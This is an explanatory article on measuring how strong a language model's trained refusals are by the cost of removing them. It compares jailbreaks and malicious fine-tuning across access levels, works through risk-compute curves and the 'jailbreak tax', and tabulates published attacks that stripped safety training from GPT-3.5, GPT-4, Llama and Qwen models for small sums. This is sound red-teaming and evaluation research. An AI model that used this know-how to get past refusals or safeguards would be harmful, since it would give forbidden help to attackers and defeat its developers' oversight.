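# Measuring the strength of an AI model's commitments by what it costs to remove them

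## What it means to measure a trained rule by the cost of removing it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, refuse some requests. For example, they will normally decline to explain how to build a bomb from household items. Developers train this behaviour into the model and want it to hold for everyone, however they word the question. A commitment is a trained rule of this kind. Attackers can break commitments, and a commitment's attack cost is the least effort a known attack needs to defeat it, given a stated level of access to the model and a stated standard for what counts as defeat. Researchers measure that effort in dollars, hours of expert time, queries sent to the model, computation, or the number of training examples an attacker has to supply.

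### Weights, training and refusal

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and they store what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set the weights in stages. In the longest stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the network an immense quantity of text from across the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network wrongly predicts how a passage continues. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge and no particular tendency to withhold any of it.

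The model learns to refuse afterwards, during fine-tuning, which adjusts its weights again by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers may show the model demonstrations of good answers, including polite refusals. They may also adjust the weights towards the kinds of answers that people rate well, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Many developers add adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and train it to refuse those attacks too. But adversarial training needs specific examples of failure to work from. Attackers keep finding new failures, and Bengio and colleagues describe the result as a game of cat and mouse.

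A model's tendency to refuse certain requests is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of chemistry and French, not in a line of code that lists forbidden topics. The training that produces refusals leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to remove the refusal. Some developers also try to keep the model from learning dangerous material by filtering it out of the pretraining text. An attacker then has the larger job of teaching the model the subject.

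### Two ways for a refusal to fail

An attacker can defeat a refusal by changing the model's weights. The model learned to refuse through fine-tuning, and malicious fine-tuning can undo this by training it further on harmful examples until it stops refusing. The change lasts, so anyone who uses the altered copy can ask for the bomb instructions in plain words and get them.

The other way is to leave the weights alone and use a jailbreak, which is a prompt or series of prompts that gets the forbidden answer out of an unaltered model. The model still refuses anyone who asks the question plainly, so the attacker has to use the jailbreak again for every new request. Some jailbreaks work on a single question, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology. A universal jailbreak is far more valuable to an attacker because, once found, it takes very little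 effort to reuse.

Malicious fine-tuning requires training examples and computation, nearly all of them needed in advance. A jailbreak requires a search for a prompt that works, which takes queries and the time of someone who knows what to try. Either attack may also make the model's answers worse. An attack that produces a fluent but useless recipe has defeated the refusal without helping the attacker much, so an attack cost means little until someone has defined success.

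### The model and the system around it

Most people never use a model on its own. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that screens content. A filter may block a question before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. Other software may monitor whole conversations for signs of misuse, and the company can close a user's account.

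A user whose request for bomb instructions fails can't easily tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked it. Testers have begun to separate the two. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, has a section that distinguishes refusals by the model from refusals by the interface around it.

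The week a team spends breaking into a chatbot measures its training, filters and monitors together, while the afternoon a team spends stripping the refusals out of a downloaded model measures only the trained commitment. A long break-in time therefore suggests that the product is well protected, but it is weak evidence that the commitment in the weights is strong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that companies may design a monitor for one category of request, such as biological misuse, and leave the system much easier to attack in other categories. A single system can therefore be hard to break on one topic and easy to break on another, even if the refusal training is equally good for both.

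### What the attacker can touch

The cost of an attack depends heavily on what the attacker can access. Bengio and colleagues describe seven degrees of openness, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are available to anyone. Three access levels matter most for the cost of defeating a refusal.

| Access level | What the attacker can do | What the developer still controls | Example |
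|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Send text and read the answers | Weights, filters, monitors, user accounts | Claude 4 |
| Fine-tuning service | Also submit training examples that alter a copy of the model | The machines, and which examples to accept | GPT-5 |
| The weights themselves | Download, run and alter the model | Licence terms at most | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |

An attacker who can only send prompts is limited to jailbreaks. Some companies also sell a fine-tuning service so that customers can adapt a model to their own work. An attacker can use it for malicious fine-tuning, but the training runs on the developer's machines and the developer may be monitoring it. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights, and the training itself is nearly the only obstacle left. The attacker can switch off any filter that came with the model and practise in private for as long as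 they like. The developer cannot fix a weakness in copies that other people hold, or recall those copies.

Full access to weights is available for capable models as well as weak ones. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Developers also can't fully control who gets this access, since a thief who copied a closed model's weights could modify them as freely as someone who downloaded an open model. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed. A company that reports the cost of breaking its system through prompts is still assuming that its weights will stay private.

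### Why a yes-or-no verdict says little

An AI model's commitments nearly always break when someone attacks them. AISI, for example, has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Reporting only whether a commitment broke therefore doesn't help anyone choose between two models, or help a developer judge whether this year's safeguards improve on last year's.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies at once, while the other refuses nine times and gives in on the tenth attempt. The usual statistic is the attack success rate, the share of test requests on which an attack gets the forbidden answer. If the tester allows ten attempts, the rate is 100% for both models, even though the second took ten times as much effort.

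Their measurements include Tulu 3, a family of open-weight models with versions saved at successive stages of training, so a base model can be compared with the finished model of the same size. On a set of 200 harmful requests, a prompts-only attack with ten attempts allowed succeeded every time against the base version and 90% of the time against the finished one. By a yes-or-no standard, both are broken. But to reach a 50% success rate, the attack needed an average of 9.2 trillion arithmetic operations per request on the base version and 25.7 trillion on the finished one. The later training nearly tripled the computation this attack needed, a modest gain that is barely visible in the success rates.

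A verdict of "unbroken" depends on how hard the tester tried. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and others on twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates close to zero. When the testers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time. The verdict is therefore informative only if it comes with an account of who tried to break the defence, what they used, and how long they spent.

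Measuring the cost of removing a rule can reveal differences between systems that would all fail a pass-or-fail test. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions and put a price on a reliable jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A reader who knows nothing about neural networks can also compare a price with an attacker's budget, and see that $300 would deter almost nobody who seriously wants to build a weapon.

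### Passwords and safes

Security engineers were already working on this problem in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder observed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that penetration exercises on many different general-purpose computers had all succeeded. One of the ideas they offered in response was the work factor, which they credited to analysts of physical security. It compares the cost of getting round a mechanism with the resources of a potential attacker. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26 × 26 × 26 × 26 = 456,976 possibilities. An intruder who types each one at a terminal, at five seconds a try, needs about 26 days of nonstop typing to try them all. A computer that tests a million a second needs less than half a second. Whether the password is adequate therefore depends on who is attacking and with what equipment.

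Cryptographers turned this into a standard unit. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a system's *security strength* by the number of operations required to break it. A strength of S bits means roughly 2<sup>S</sup> operations, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. The four-letter password has a strength of just under 19 bits. NIST no longer considers 80 bits sufficient, and the levels it now recognises run from 112 to 256 bits. Calling a 128-bit cipher secure means that no attacker has the resources to break it by trying every key, even though this is possible in principle.

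Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a work factor is easy to calculate when the attacker's best option is to try every possibility in turn, but that many mechanisms fail because somebody finds a mistake in them. It is very hard to estimate reliably how long that will take. The warning applies to language models because jailbreaking is much more like finding a mistake than guessing a password. No formula gives the number of attempts a refusal will withstand, so the only way to find out is to have people or programs attack it.

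Safe testers work the same way. UL Solutions' *Residential Security Container Standard Revised* (2017) explains how the product-testing company grades gun safes. Until 2016 every gun safe got the same test, a five-minute attack with common hand tools, so buyers could not tell a safe that barely passed from one that would have lasted much longer. The revised standard has three levels. At level one, a single technician attacks the safe for five minutes with drills, screwdrivers and hammers. At level two, two technicians have ten minutes and heavier equipment, including high-speed carbide drills, and the safe fails if they make an opening of six square inches in its front. Level three also lasts ten minutes but allows still more aggressive tools, and the safe fails if the opening reaches two square inches. The standard, as the testing firm Intertek reproduces it, specifies that the ten minutes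 are "net working time".

Commercial safes are rated by the kinds of attack they resist and for how long. The classes in ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) run from TL-15, for a safe that resists tools, to TXTL-60X6, for one that also resists torches and explosives. The number is the resistance time in minutes, and X6 means that the protection covers all six sides (Moore, 2015, *Safes 101*). A US rule on storing controlled drugs, *Physical security controls for non-practitioners* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2002), sets a separate figure for each kind of attack. It specifies a safe or steel cabinet that withstands 10 man-minutes of forced entry, 30 man-minutes of surreptitious entry and 20 man-hours of lock manipulation.

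To be useful, an attack cost for a language model must include the same details: who attacked, with what access and tools, for how long, and what they had to achieve. Unlike safecracking, though, an attack on a model can be copied. A burglar who has opened one safe must start again on the next, but someone who has fine-tuned the refusals out of an open-weight model can post the altered weights online for anyone to download. A universal jailbreak is as easy to share, at least until the developer finds and blocks it. A tester therefore measures the cost to the first attacker, and the cost to later ones may be almost zero.

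Measuring a commitment by the cost of removing it leaves three questions open. The first is how to estimate that cost, since each attempt at removal reflects the skill and patience of the people who made it. The second is how the cost changes as models grow larger and attackers make more attempts. The third is whether the cost measures credibility, in the economists' sense of a credible commitment, or whether a rule that anyone can pay to remove doesn't count as a commitment at all.

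## How attack cost is defined and plotted

An attack cost means little without knowing what the attacker could access, the unit of effort, what counted as success, and which attacks the testers tried. Researchers who test image classifiers (programs that label pictures) learned to state such details in advance. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that without a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, claims about a defence are often either impossible or trivially easy to disprove.

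### The four details

Access includes what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography, and assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, because a defender can't rely on keeping a design secret. Access also includes other models, since someone who can only send prompts to a closed model may still be able to download an open one and develop attacks on it. Ehghaghi and colleagues tuned an attack on one open model's weights and then tried it on a different model, Qwen3-8B, without using that model's weights, and it succeeded on 15% of requests.

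The unit of effort can be any of several things, and each leaves something out.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Examples the attacker supplies for malicious fine-tuning | The work of writing them, and the computation |
| Training steps | Updates to the model's weights | The size of the model and of each update |
| Queries | Prompts sent to the target model | Work on the attacker's own machines |
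| Floating-point operations | Arithmetic by every model the attack uses | Human effort, and the risk of a ban |
| Expert hours | A person's working time | Differences in skill, and the computation |
| Dollars | Anything with a price | Skills and access that nobody sells |

Ehghaghi and colleagues count floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a computer performs on decimal numbers. This count is the same on any hardware and can be converted into energy, machine time or dollars with the right conversion factor. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead counts queries to the target model, and separately counts calls to any helper model that writes the prompts. The paper objects that companies generally don't reveal how many operations their closed models perform, so outsiders can only estimate the figure. It adds that queries are scarce for the attacker, because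 companies limit how many a user can send and may suspend accounts that keep sending hostile ones.

In their comparison of eleven attacks on five models, one attack used an average of only 3.9 queries per request but called its helper model many times. Another tried random variations of the wording, using 42.5 queries and no helper. An attacker worried about a ban would prefer the first, while one without a helper model could still use the second. Queries are therefore a suitable measure of cost for a hosted model, whose operator can ban users, and computation is suitable for a downloaded model, which no operator monitors.

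The standard of success also needs to be defined carefully. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison in which one attack on a Llama 2 model scored 89% and another scored 31%. The testers scored the first attack on the best of 392 answers to each request, and the second on a single answer. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, at least one of 392 tries will succeed 98% of the time.

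The choice of requests also affects the measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a benchmark of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found one about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Answering it doesn't break a commitment, so counting the answer as a successful attack makes the model's commitments look easier to remove than they are.

The last detail, the set of attacks, turns the definition into a minimum. Let A be the set of attacks that testers tried at a given access level, and let c(a) be what attack a spent, in the chosen unit, to reach the chosen standard. Then:

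measured attack cost = the smallest c(a) among all attacks a in A

### From attempts to a curve

Ehghaghi and colleagues base their framework on the compute needed for a forward pass, which is one run of text through the network. For each token (a word or piece of a word), each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N weights performs about 2NL operations on L tokens. A model with eight billion weights therefore performs about 2 × 8 billion × 250 = 4 trillion operations, or 4 TFLOPs, on 250 tokens.

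They then calculate the compute needed for a single attempt at each of three attacks. The template attack disguises the request using one of several prewritten templates. It takes one pass through the target model and one through a judge, a second model that decides whether the answer was harmful. The iterative attack adds a pass through a helper model that rewrites the request after each failure. The gradient attack uses the target's weights to search for text that makes a refusal less likely. The search alone takes the equivalent of about 131 passes per attempt.

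Each request gets up to ten attempts, and the attack stops when the judge records a success. The risk at a given number of attempts is the share of requests the attack has broken by then. The average cumulative compute is the number of operations used on all requests so far, divided by the number of requests. Suppose there are four requests and each attempt takes 5 TFLOPs. One request breaks on the first attempt, one on the second and one on the fourth, and the last is still unbroken after four attempts.

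| Attempts allowed | Requests broken | Risk | Attempts used in total | Average compute per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 4 | 5 TFLOPs |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 7 | 8.75 TFLOPs |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 9 | 11.25 TFLOPs |
| 4 | 3 | 75% | 11 | 13.75 TFLOPs |

A risk-compute curve, this framework's version of a cost curve, plots risk (vertical axis) against average compute (horizontal axis). A strong model's curve stays low even as compute grows large.

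Two numbers summarise the curve. Compute to 50% risk is the average compute at which the attack has first broken at least half of the requests, which is 8.75 TFLOPs in the example. If the attack never gets that far, Ehghaghi and colleagues record infinity. The other number, average efficiency, is meant to measure the risk an attacker gains per operation. Their formula divides the area under the curve by the largest average compute, which gives the curve's average height, a number without units. However, their results are in risk per TFLOP and look more like the final success rate divided by the compute used. For example, they list an efficiency of 0.0010 for an attack that reached 52% risk and needed about 521 TFLOPs to reach 50%. On either reading, a higher figure is better for the attacker.

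Comparisons between models are safer to rely on than the absolute totals. The totals include the judge's computation, though an attacker who can recognise a useful answer doesn't need a judge. Also, at the paper's average judge input of roughly 2,000 tokens, a judge with eight billion weights would use about 32 TFLOPs per answer, which is more than the 9.2 TFLOPs the paper reports for breaking half the requests on one of its models.

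### A commitment that weakened during training

Applying the framework to intermediate versions of Tulu 3 shows how attack cost changes over training. After pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on demonstrations of good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Finally, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. The table gives the compute to 50% risk, in TFLOPs, for the eight-billion-weight version after each stage.

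| Stage | Template attack | Iterative attack | Gradient attack | Template success after ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 | 100% |
| SFT | 52.4 | Not reached | Not reached | 50% |
| DPO | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 | 67% |
| RLVR (final) | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 | 90% |

Under the template attack, SFT raised the model's attack cost nearly sixfold. The next two stages then cut it by about half, leaving the final version's attack cost at nearly three times the base version's. Comparing only the base and final versions would miss the drop after SFT.

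Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that DPO fits the model too closely to a fixed set of preferences that includes few attacks, and that RLVR's all-or-nothing rewards can make careful refusal a lower priority. They didn't test either explanation experimentally. The success rates in the last column show the same decline, so the compute figures here mainly add a sense of scale. The 52.4 is borderline because the attack only just broke half the requests within ten attempts. If the threshold were 60%, the SFT version would have no figure.

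### Why a measured cost is an upper limit

A tester who tried only the gradient attack on the final version of Tulu 3 would have reported a cost of 503.6 TFLOPs. Adding the iterative attack lowers this to 72.4, and adding the template attack lowers it to 25.7, about a twentieth of the first figure, for the same model. Adding more attacks can't raise the minimum, so the minimum cost across all possible attacks is at most 25.7 TFLOPs, and nobody knows how much lower it might be. Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't try attacks designed around each model's defences, which they expect would tighten their estimates.

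A low measured cost is strong evidence that a commitment is weak, because somebody has already broken it at that cost. If the measured cost is high, the commitment may be strong, or the testers may have missed a lower-cost attack. Setting a lower limit would require a mathematical proof that no attack can succeed for less. Carlini and colleagues explain that such proofs exist for some image classifiers, but that they generally cover only specific images and small changes to them, and often require too much computation even for modest networks.

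The entries marked "not reached" are censored estimates. They mean that a successful attack would take more than ten attempts' worth of computation, not that the model is unbreakable.

### Different attacks, different rankings

Attack cost is harder to use because different attacks can rank the same models differently. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with extra reinforcement learning for safety. The table gives the compute needed to reach 50% risk, with the success rate after ten attempts in brackets.

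| Attack | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 21.2 TFLOPs (86%) | 24.5 TFLOPs (83%) |
| Iterative | 31.3 TFLOPs (98%) | 44.8 TFLOPs (75%) |
| Gradient | Not reached (36%) | 189.0 TFLOPs (67%) |

The safety training made the model harder to break with the first two attacks and much easier to break with the third. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training material, which consisted of hostile prompts in ordinary language. The gradient attack often produces strings of text unlike those prompts.

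The template attack takes the least compute on both models. Because attack cost is defined as a minimum, it is 24.5 TFLOPs for the safety-trained model and 21.2 TFLOPs for the other, so the safety-trained model is slightly stronger. The gradient result matters less than it first appears for an attacker trying to minimize compute, since breaking the safety-trained model that way takes nearly eight times as much compute as the template attack.

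Which model ranks as safer also depends on the kind of harm the attacker wants to cause. Under the template attack, the compute needed to reach 50% risk on the safety-trained model varies about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment near the top of the range and cybercrime near the bottom. For cybercrime and illegal activities, an attacker gains more per operation from the safety-trained model than from the original.

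Carlini and colleagues recommend recording the best result that any attack achieved on each input, and warn against reporting only that one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y. If one attack succeeds on 50 of 100 requests and a second succeeds on the other 50, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who has both can succeed on all 100.

Reducing the curve to a single score can hide large differences in how many queries an attack needs. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a success rate that deducts points for extra queries, but with the settings in its experiments, every successful attack scores between 0.8 and 1. A model that fails only on the last permitted query therefore scores at most 0.2 better than one that fails on the first.

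### Raising the budget until the curve goes flat

Any model can look strong when the attack budget is small, so testers need a rule for when to stop increasing it. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of attack steps and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the original budget was too small. They see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps of computation but not 1,000.

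Some attacks on language models keep improving well past ten attempts. He et al. tested two of them on Llama 3.1 8B. With five queries allowed per request, an attack that uses a helper model to explore different rewrites succeeded 60.5% of the time, and one that tries random variations succeeded 43.5% of the time. With 100 queries, the random attack succeeded more often, at 96.0% compared with 91.5%. A tester who stopped at five queries would have underestimated both attacks and misjudged which one works better for an attacker who can make 100.

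A flat curve doesn't prove that the tester has found the minimum either, because it may only show the limit of one attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an image classifier whose developers reported 48.4% accuracy under attack. An attack with 50 steps reduced this to 20%, and one with 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Further steps made no difference, so by the doubling rule the test was complete. But running the attack three times on each image reduced accuracy to 7%, and a different kind of attack, repeated on the images still labelled correctly, then reduced it to zero.

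### Counting only useful answers

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, set out to measure how much a jailbreak damages the model's answers. Grading real bomb instructions requires expertise, and it also requires an unrestricted version of the model for comparison. They avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in maths and biology. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

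jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

The accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions that the model actually answered, so an ordinary refusal doesn't count as damage.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. A jailbreak in which a helper model rephrases the question cut this to about 8%, a tax of 91%. Fine-tuning the refusals away barely reduced accuracy. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak worked and how large its tax was. They also found that the tax was about the same for larger models, up to 405 billion weights, as for smaller ones.

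These results gave developers some reason to hope that even a successful jailbreak would leave the attacker with a much worse model. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that this protection shrinks as models improve. They tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and tested the jailbroken models on biology questions. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its original accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%, and only 2% under the strongest jailbreak in the study.

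The two studies reached different conclusions about whether the tax is smaller for more capable models, but they also used different attacks. The largest taxes in the 2025 study came from jailbreaks that rewrite the question, which can lose information the model needs. In the later study, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks hide the question in a cipher, and stronger models are better at decoding ciphers. Opus 4.5 could read several that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. The later study is good evidence that the tax from cipher attacks is smaller for more capable models, but weaker evidence about rewriting attacks.

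Some of the tax also remains. Across all five models, Zhu and colleagues measured an average loss of 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relied most on recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. The study covers only one company's models, and most of its jailbreaks no longer get past that company's filters. It still sensibly advises developers not to assume that a jailbroken model will be much less capable.

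Success should therefore be judged by comparing the answer the attacker gets with what the model would say without safeguards. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a scale from 0, for an answer that doesn't help at all, to 1, for one as helpful as the unprotected model's. For each red team member, a person who attacks the system on the developer's behalf, they plot a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards. If the system would have banned the attacker's account, the developer adds the time it would take to get round the ban.

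Most researchers use another language model to grade the answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with 6,642 human-verified labels and finds that the judges often do little better than chance. Many attacks had inflated success rates because the judges counted harmless answers as harmful.

One of the examples that Ehghaghi and colleagues publish is probably a false success. The original request was for help downloading pirated files without getting caught. By the tenth attempt, the helper model had turned it into a question about sharing open-source software. The target model gave ordinary advice on that subject, and the judge recorded a success. False successes undermine the argument that a measured cost is an upper limit, because they end the attack early and make the cost look too low.

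A judge's errors can also distort comparisons between systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack breaks each of two systems half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge's errors are mostly failed attacks counted as successes on one system and mostly missed successes on the other, the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. The first system then looks weaker, although both are equally easy to break.

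### One-off and per-use costs

An attacker pays some costs once and others with every request. If finding a reusable jailbreak costs F and each use costs v, then n answers cost F + nv in total, or F/n + v each. Suppose the search costs $300 and each use costs 10 cents. A single answer costs $300.10, but a thousand answers cost 40 cents each.

Published figures often measure only one of the two costs. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a one-off cost in dollars, which is the amount an attacker should expect to spend to find a jailbreak that works on a set share of the requests in a domain. *TRACE* (2026) uses the cost per successful jailbreak, which is the average effort per request divided by the success rate. In the earlier example with four requests, the attack used an average of 8.75 TFLOPs per request and broke half of them, so each success took 17.5 TFLOPs. *TRACE* then divides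 this cost by the same figure for the undefended model. A result of 3 would mean that the defence tripled the effort needed for each success.

The Tulu 3 and Qwen3 figures are also averages per request, because the attacks start over on each one. Counting this way can miss the work of preparing an attack. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), which also counts operations, acknowledges that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would be counted as taking none. The template attack's figure likewise leaves out the work of inventing its disguises, which somebody else had already done.

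In the strongest jailbreak that Zhu and colleagues tested, nearly all the effort went into an automated search done beforehand. The search produced 135 pieces of text that an attacker can place in front of a question, and the researchers picked one at random each time. Malicious fine-tuning also requires nearly all its effort before the attacker asks a question.

Any loss of capability adds to the cost per use. If a jailbreak makes half of the answers wrong, the attacker has to ask more often and needs some way to tell which answers are right. Developers of hosted systems can also find a jailbreak and block it, so that attackers incur the one-off cost again. They can't do this for a downloaded model.

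## How much fine-tuning removes a refusal

Researchers have fine-tuned the refusals out of many models for less than $250 each, and out of some for less than a dollar. Most of these attacks used between ten and a few thousand training examples. The published prices often cover only the computation, but an attacker also needs access to the model, training data, and a way to check that the altered model's answers are correct.

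### The first measurements

In October 2023, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could alter only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the chat version of Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested both on 330 harmful requests based on the two companies' lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 rated each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

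Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples raised its share of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than 20 cents. With Llama 2 7B, ten examples and five weight updates raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0%. Fifty examples raised it to 80.3%, and a hundred raised it no further.

The same researchers found that fine-tuning can also weaken refusals when nobody is trying to remove them. After they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a popular set of harmless instructions, its share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists this as an accident risk, because a business that adapts a model to its own work may weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

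Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, showed that models from different developers had the same problem. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models from five organisations, using 100 examples and at most one GPU-hour (an hour's use of one specialised AI chip) for each. The models answered between 0% and 25.5% of 200 forbidden questions before fine-tuning, and between 98.0% and 99.5% afterwards.

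The team also tested how the number of fine-tuning examples affected the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2. The model answered 0% of forbidden questions with no examples, 93.0% with 50, 99.5% with 100, and 100% with 500 or 2,000. Meta had used about 100,000 examples in the model's safety training, roughly a thousand times as many as the team needed to undo it.

The attackers' training data was entirely in English and left out the three categories of harm that the test questions came from. The altered model still answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French, so the attack had weakened refusal in general. It did little damage to the model's other abilities, and the average score on six standard benchmarks fell from 55.8 to 55.1.

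In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) used 340 examples to raise the rate of harmful answers from GPT-4, the most capable model of the time, from 6.8% to 94.9%, even though its developer controlled the training. They estimated the total cost at under $245, including the work of writing the examples. The fine-tuned model answered ten of 16 harder requests at once and the other six only after further prompting, so some of its tendency to refuse remained.

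The computation soon became much cheaper. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Lermen and others, who undid the safety training of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 for under $200 of computation. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, did the same to Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for under $2.50. The eight-billion-weight version took five minutes and cost under 50 cents, or took 30 minutes on a free online service. Volkov estimates that the job took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023, and credits the fall to better training algorithms.

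Volkov counts any attempt to answer a harmful request as a success, whether or not the answer is any good. The evidence that Llama 3 kept its abilities is that it scored about as well as before on multiple-choice exams. Testing the harmful answers themselves would give stronger evidence.

### Reinforcement learning, 2025 and 2026

The early attacks mostly trained a model to imitate harmful answers, which can damage the model. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed this by comparing imitation with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. Both methods used similar amounts of computation. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It lists the imitation attack at three strengths, which differ in how far each update moves the weights.

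| Attack on Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful answers | School maths | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 89.4% | 15.0% |
| Imitation, gentle | 30.0% | 87.6% | 30.4% |
| Imitation, medium | 65.5% | 33.2% | 52.1% |
| Imitation, strong | 68.1% | 49.4% | 11.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.6% | 89.2% | 65.3% |

The last column shows the share of correct answers to specialist questions that the researchers reworded to make their malicious purpose explicit. The unaltered model scores low because it is trained to refuse such questions, while the model under the strongest imitation attack answers them but gets most wrong. Reinforcement learning removed more refusals than any of the imitation attacks and barely changed the model's maths performance. It took 100 updates and 50 minutes on two GPUs. The attackers also had to supply only the harmful requests, not answers to them, so the data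 is easier to prepare.

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers reported undoing the safety training of 15 open-weight models, with up to 20 billion weights each, by applying reinforcement learning with a single, fairly mild request for a fake news article (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B became more willing to answer in every category of a standard safety benchmark, including categories unrelated to fake news.

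Training on one request takes more than a tenth of the effort of training on ten examples, because during reinforcement learning the model writes many answers to the same request and a second model has to score them all. The number of examples was a reasonable measure of effort when attackers had to supply the answers, but computation is a better measure for attacks that use reinforcement learning.

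The table below collects the main results. "Service" means a fine-tuning service run by the developer.

| Date | Model | Access | Examples or steps | Money or GPU time | Harmful answers, before and after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Service | 10 examples | Under $0.20 | 1.8% → 88.8% | Qi and colleagues |
| 2023 | Llama 2 7B | Weights | 10 examples, 5 steps | – | 0.3% → 50.0% | Qi and colleagues |
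| 2023 | Llama 2 13B | Weights | 100 examples | 1 GPU-hour | 0% → 99.5% | Yang and colleagues |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | Service | 340 examples | Under $245, with data | 6.8% → 94.9% | Zhan and colleagues |
| 2024 | Llama 3 8B | Weights | About 5,000 examples | Under $0.50 | Far fewer refusals | Volkov |
| 2024 | Llama 3 70B | Weights | About 5,000 examples | Under $2.50 | Far fewer refusals | Volkov |
| 2025 | Qwen2.5-7B | Weights | 4,000 requests, 100 steps | 1.7 GPU-hours | 5.8% → 78.6% | Feng and colleagues |
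| 2026 | 15 models, up to 20B | Weights | 1 request | – | More harmful answers across categories | Microsoft |

After fine-tuning on 100 examples, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers 80.0% of the time in tests by Qi's team and 98.5% of the time in tests by Yang's team. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because Qi's team counted only answers with the worst possible rating, while Yang's team counted any answer that did not refuse.

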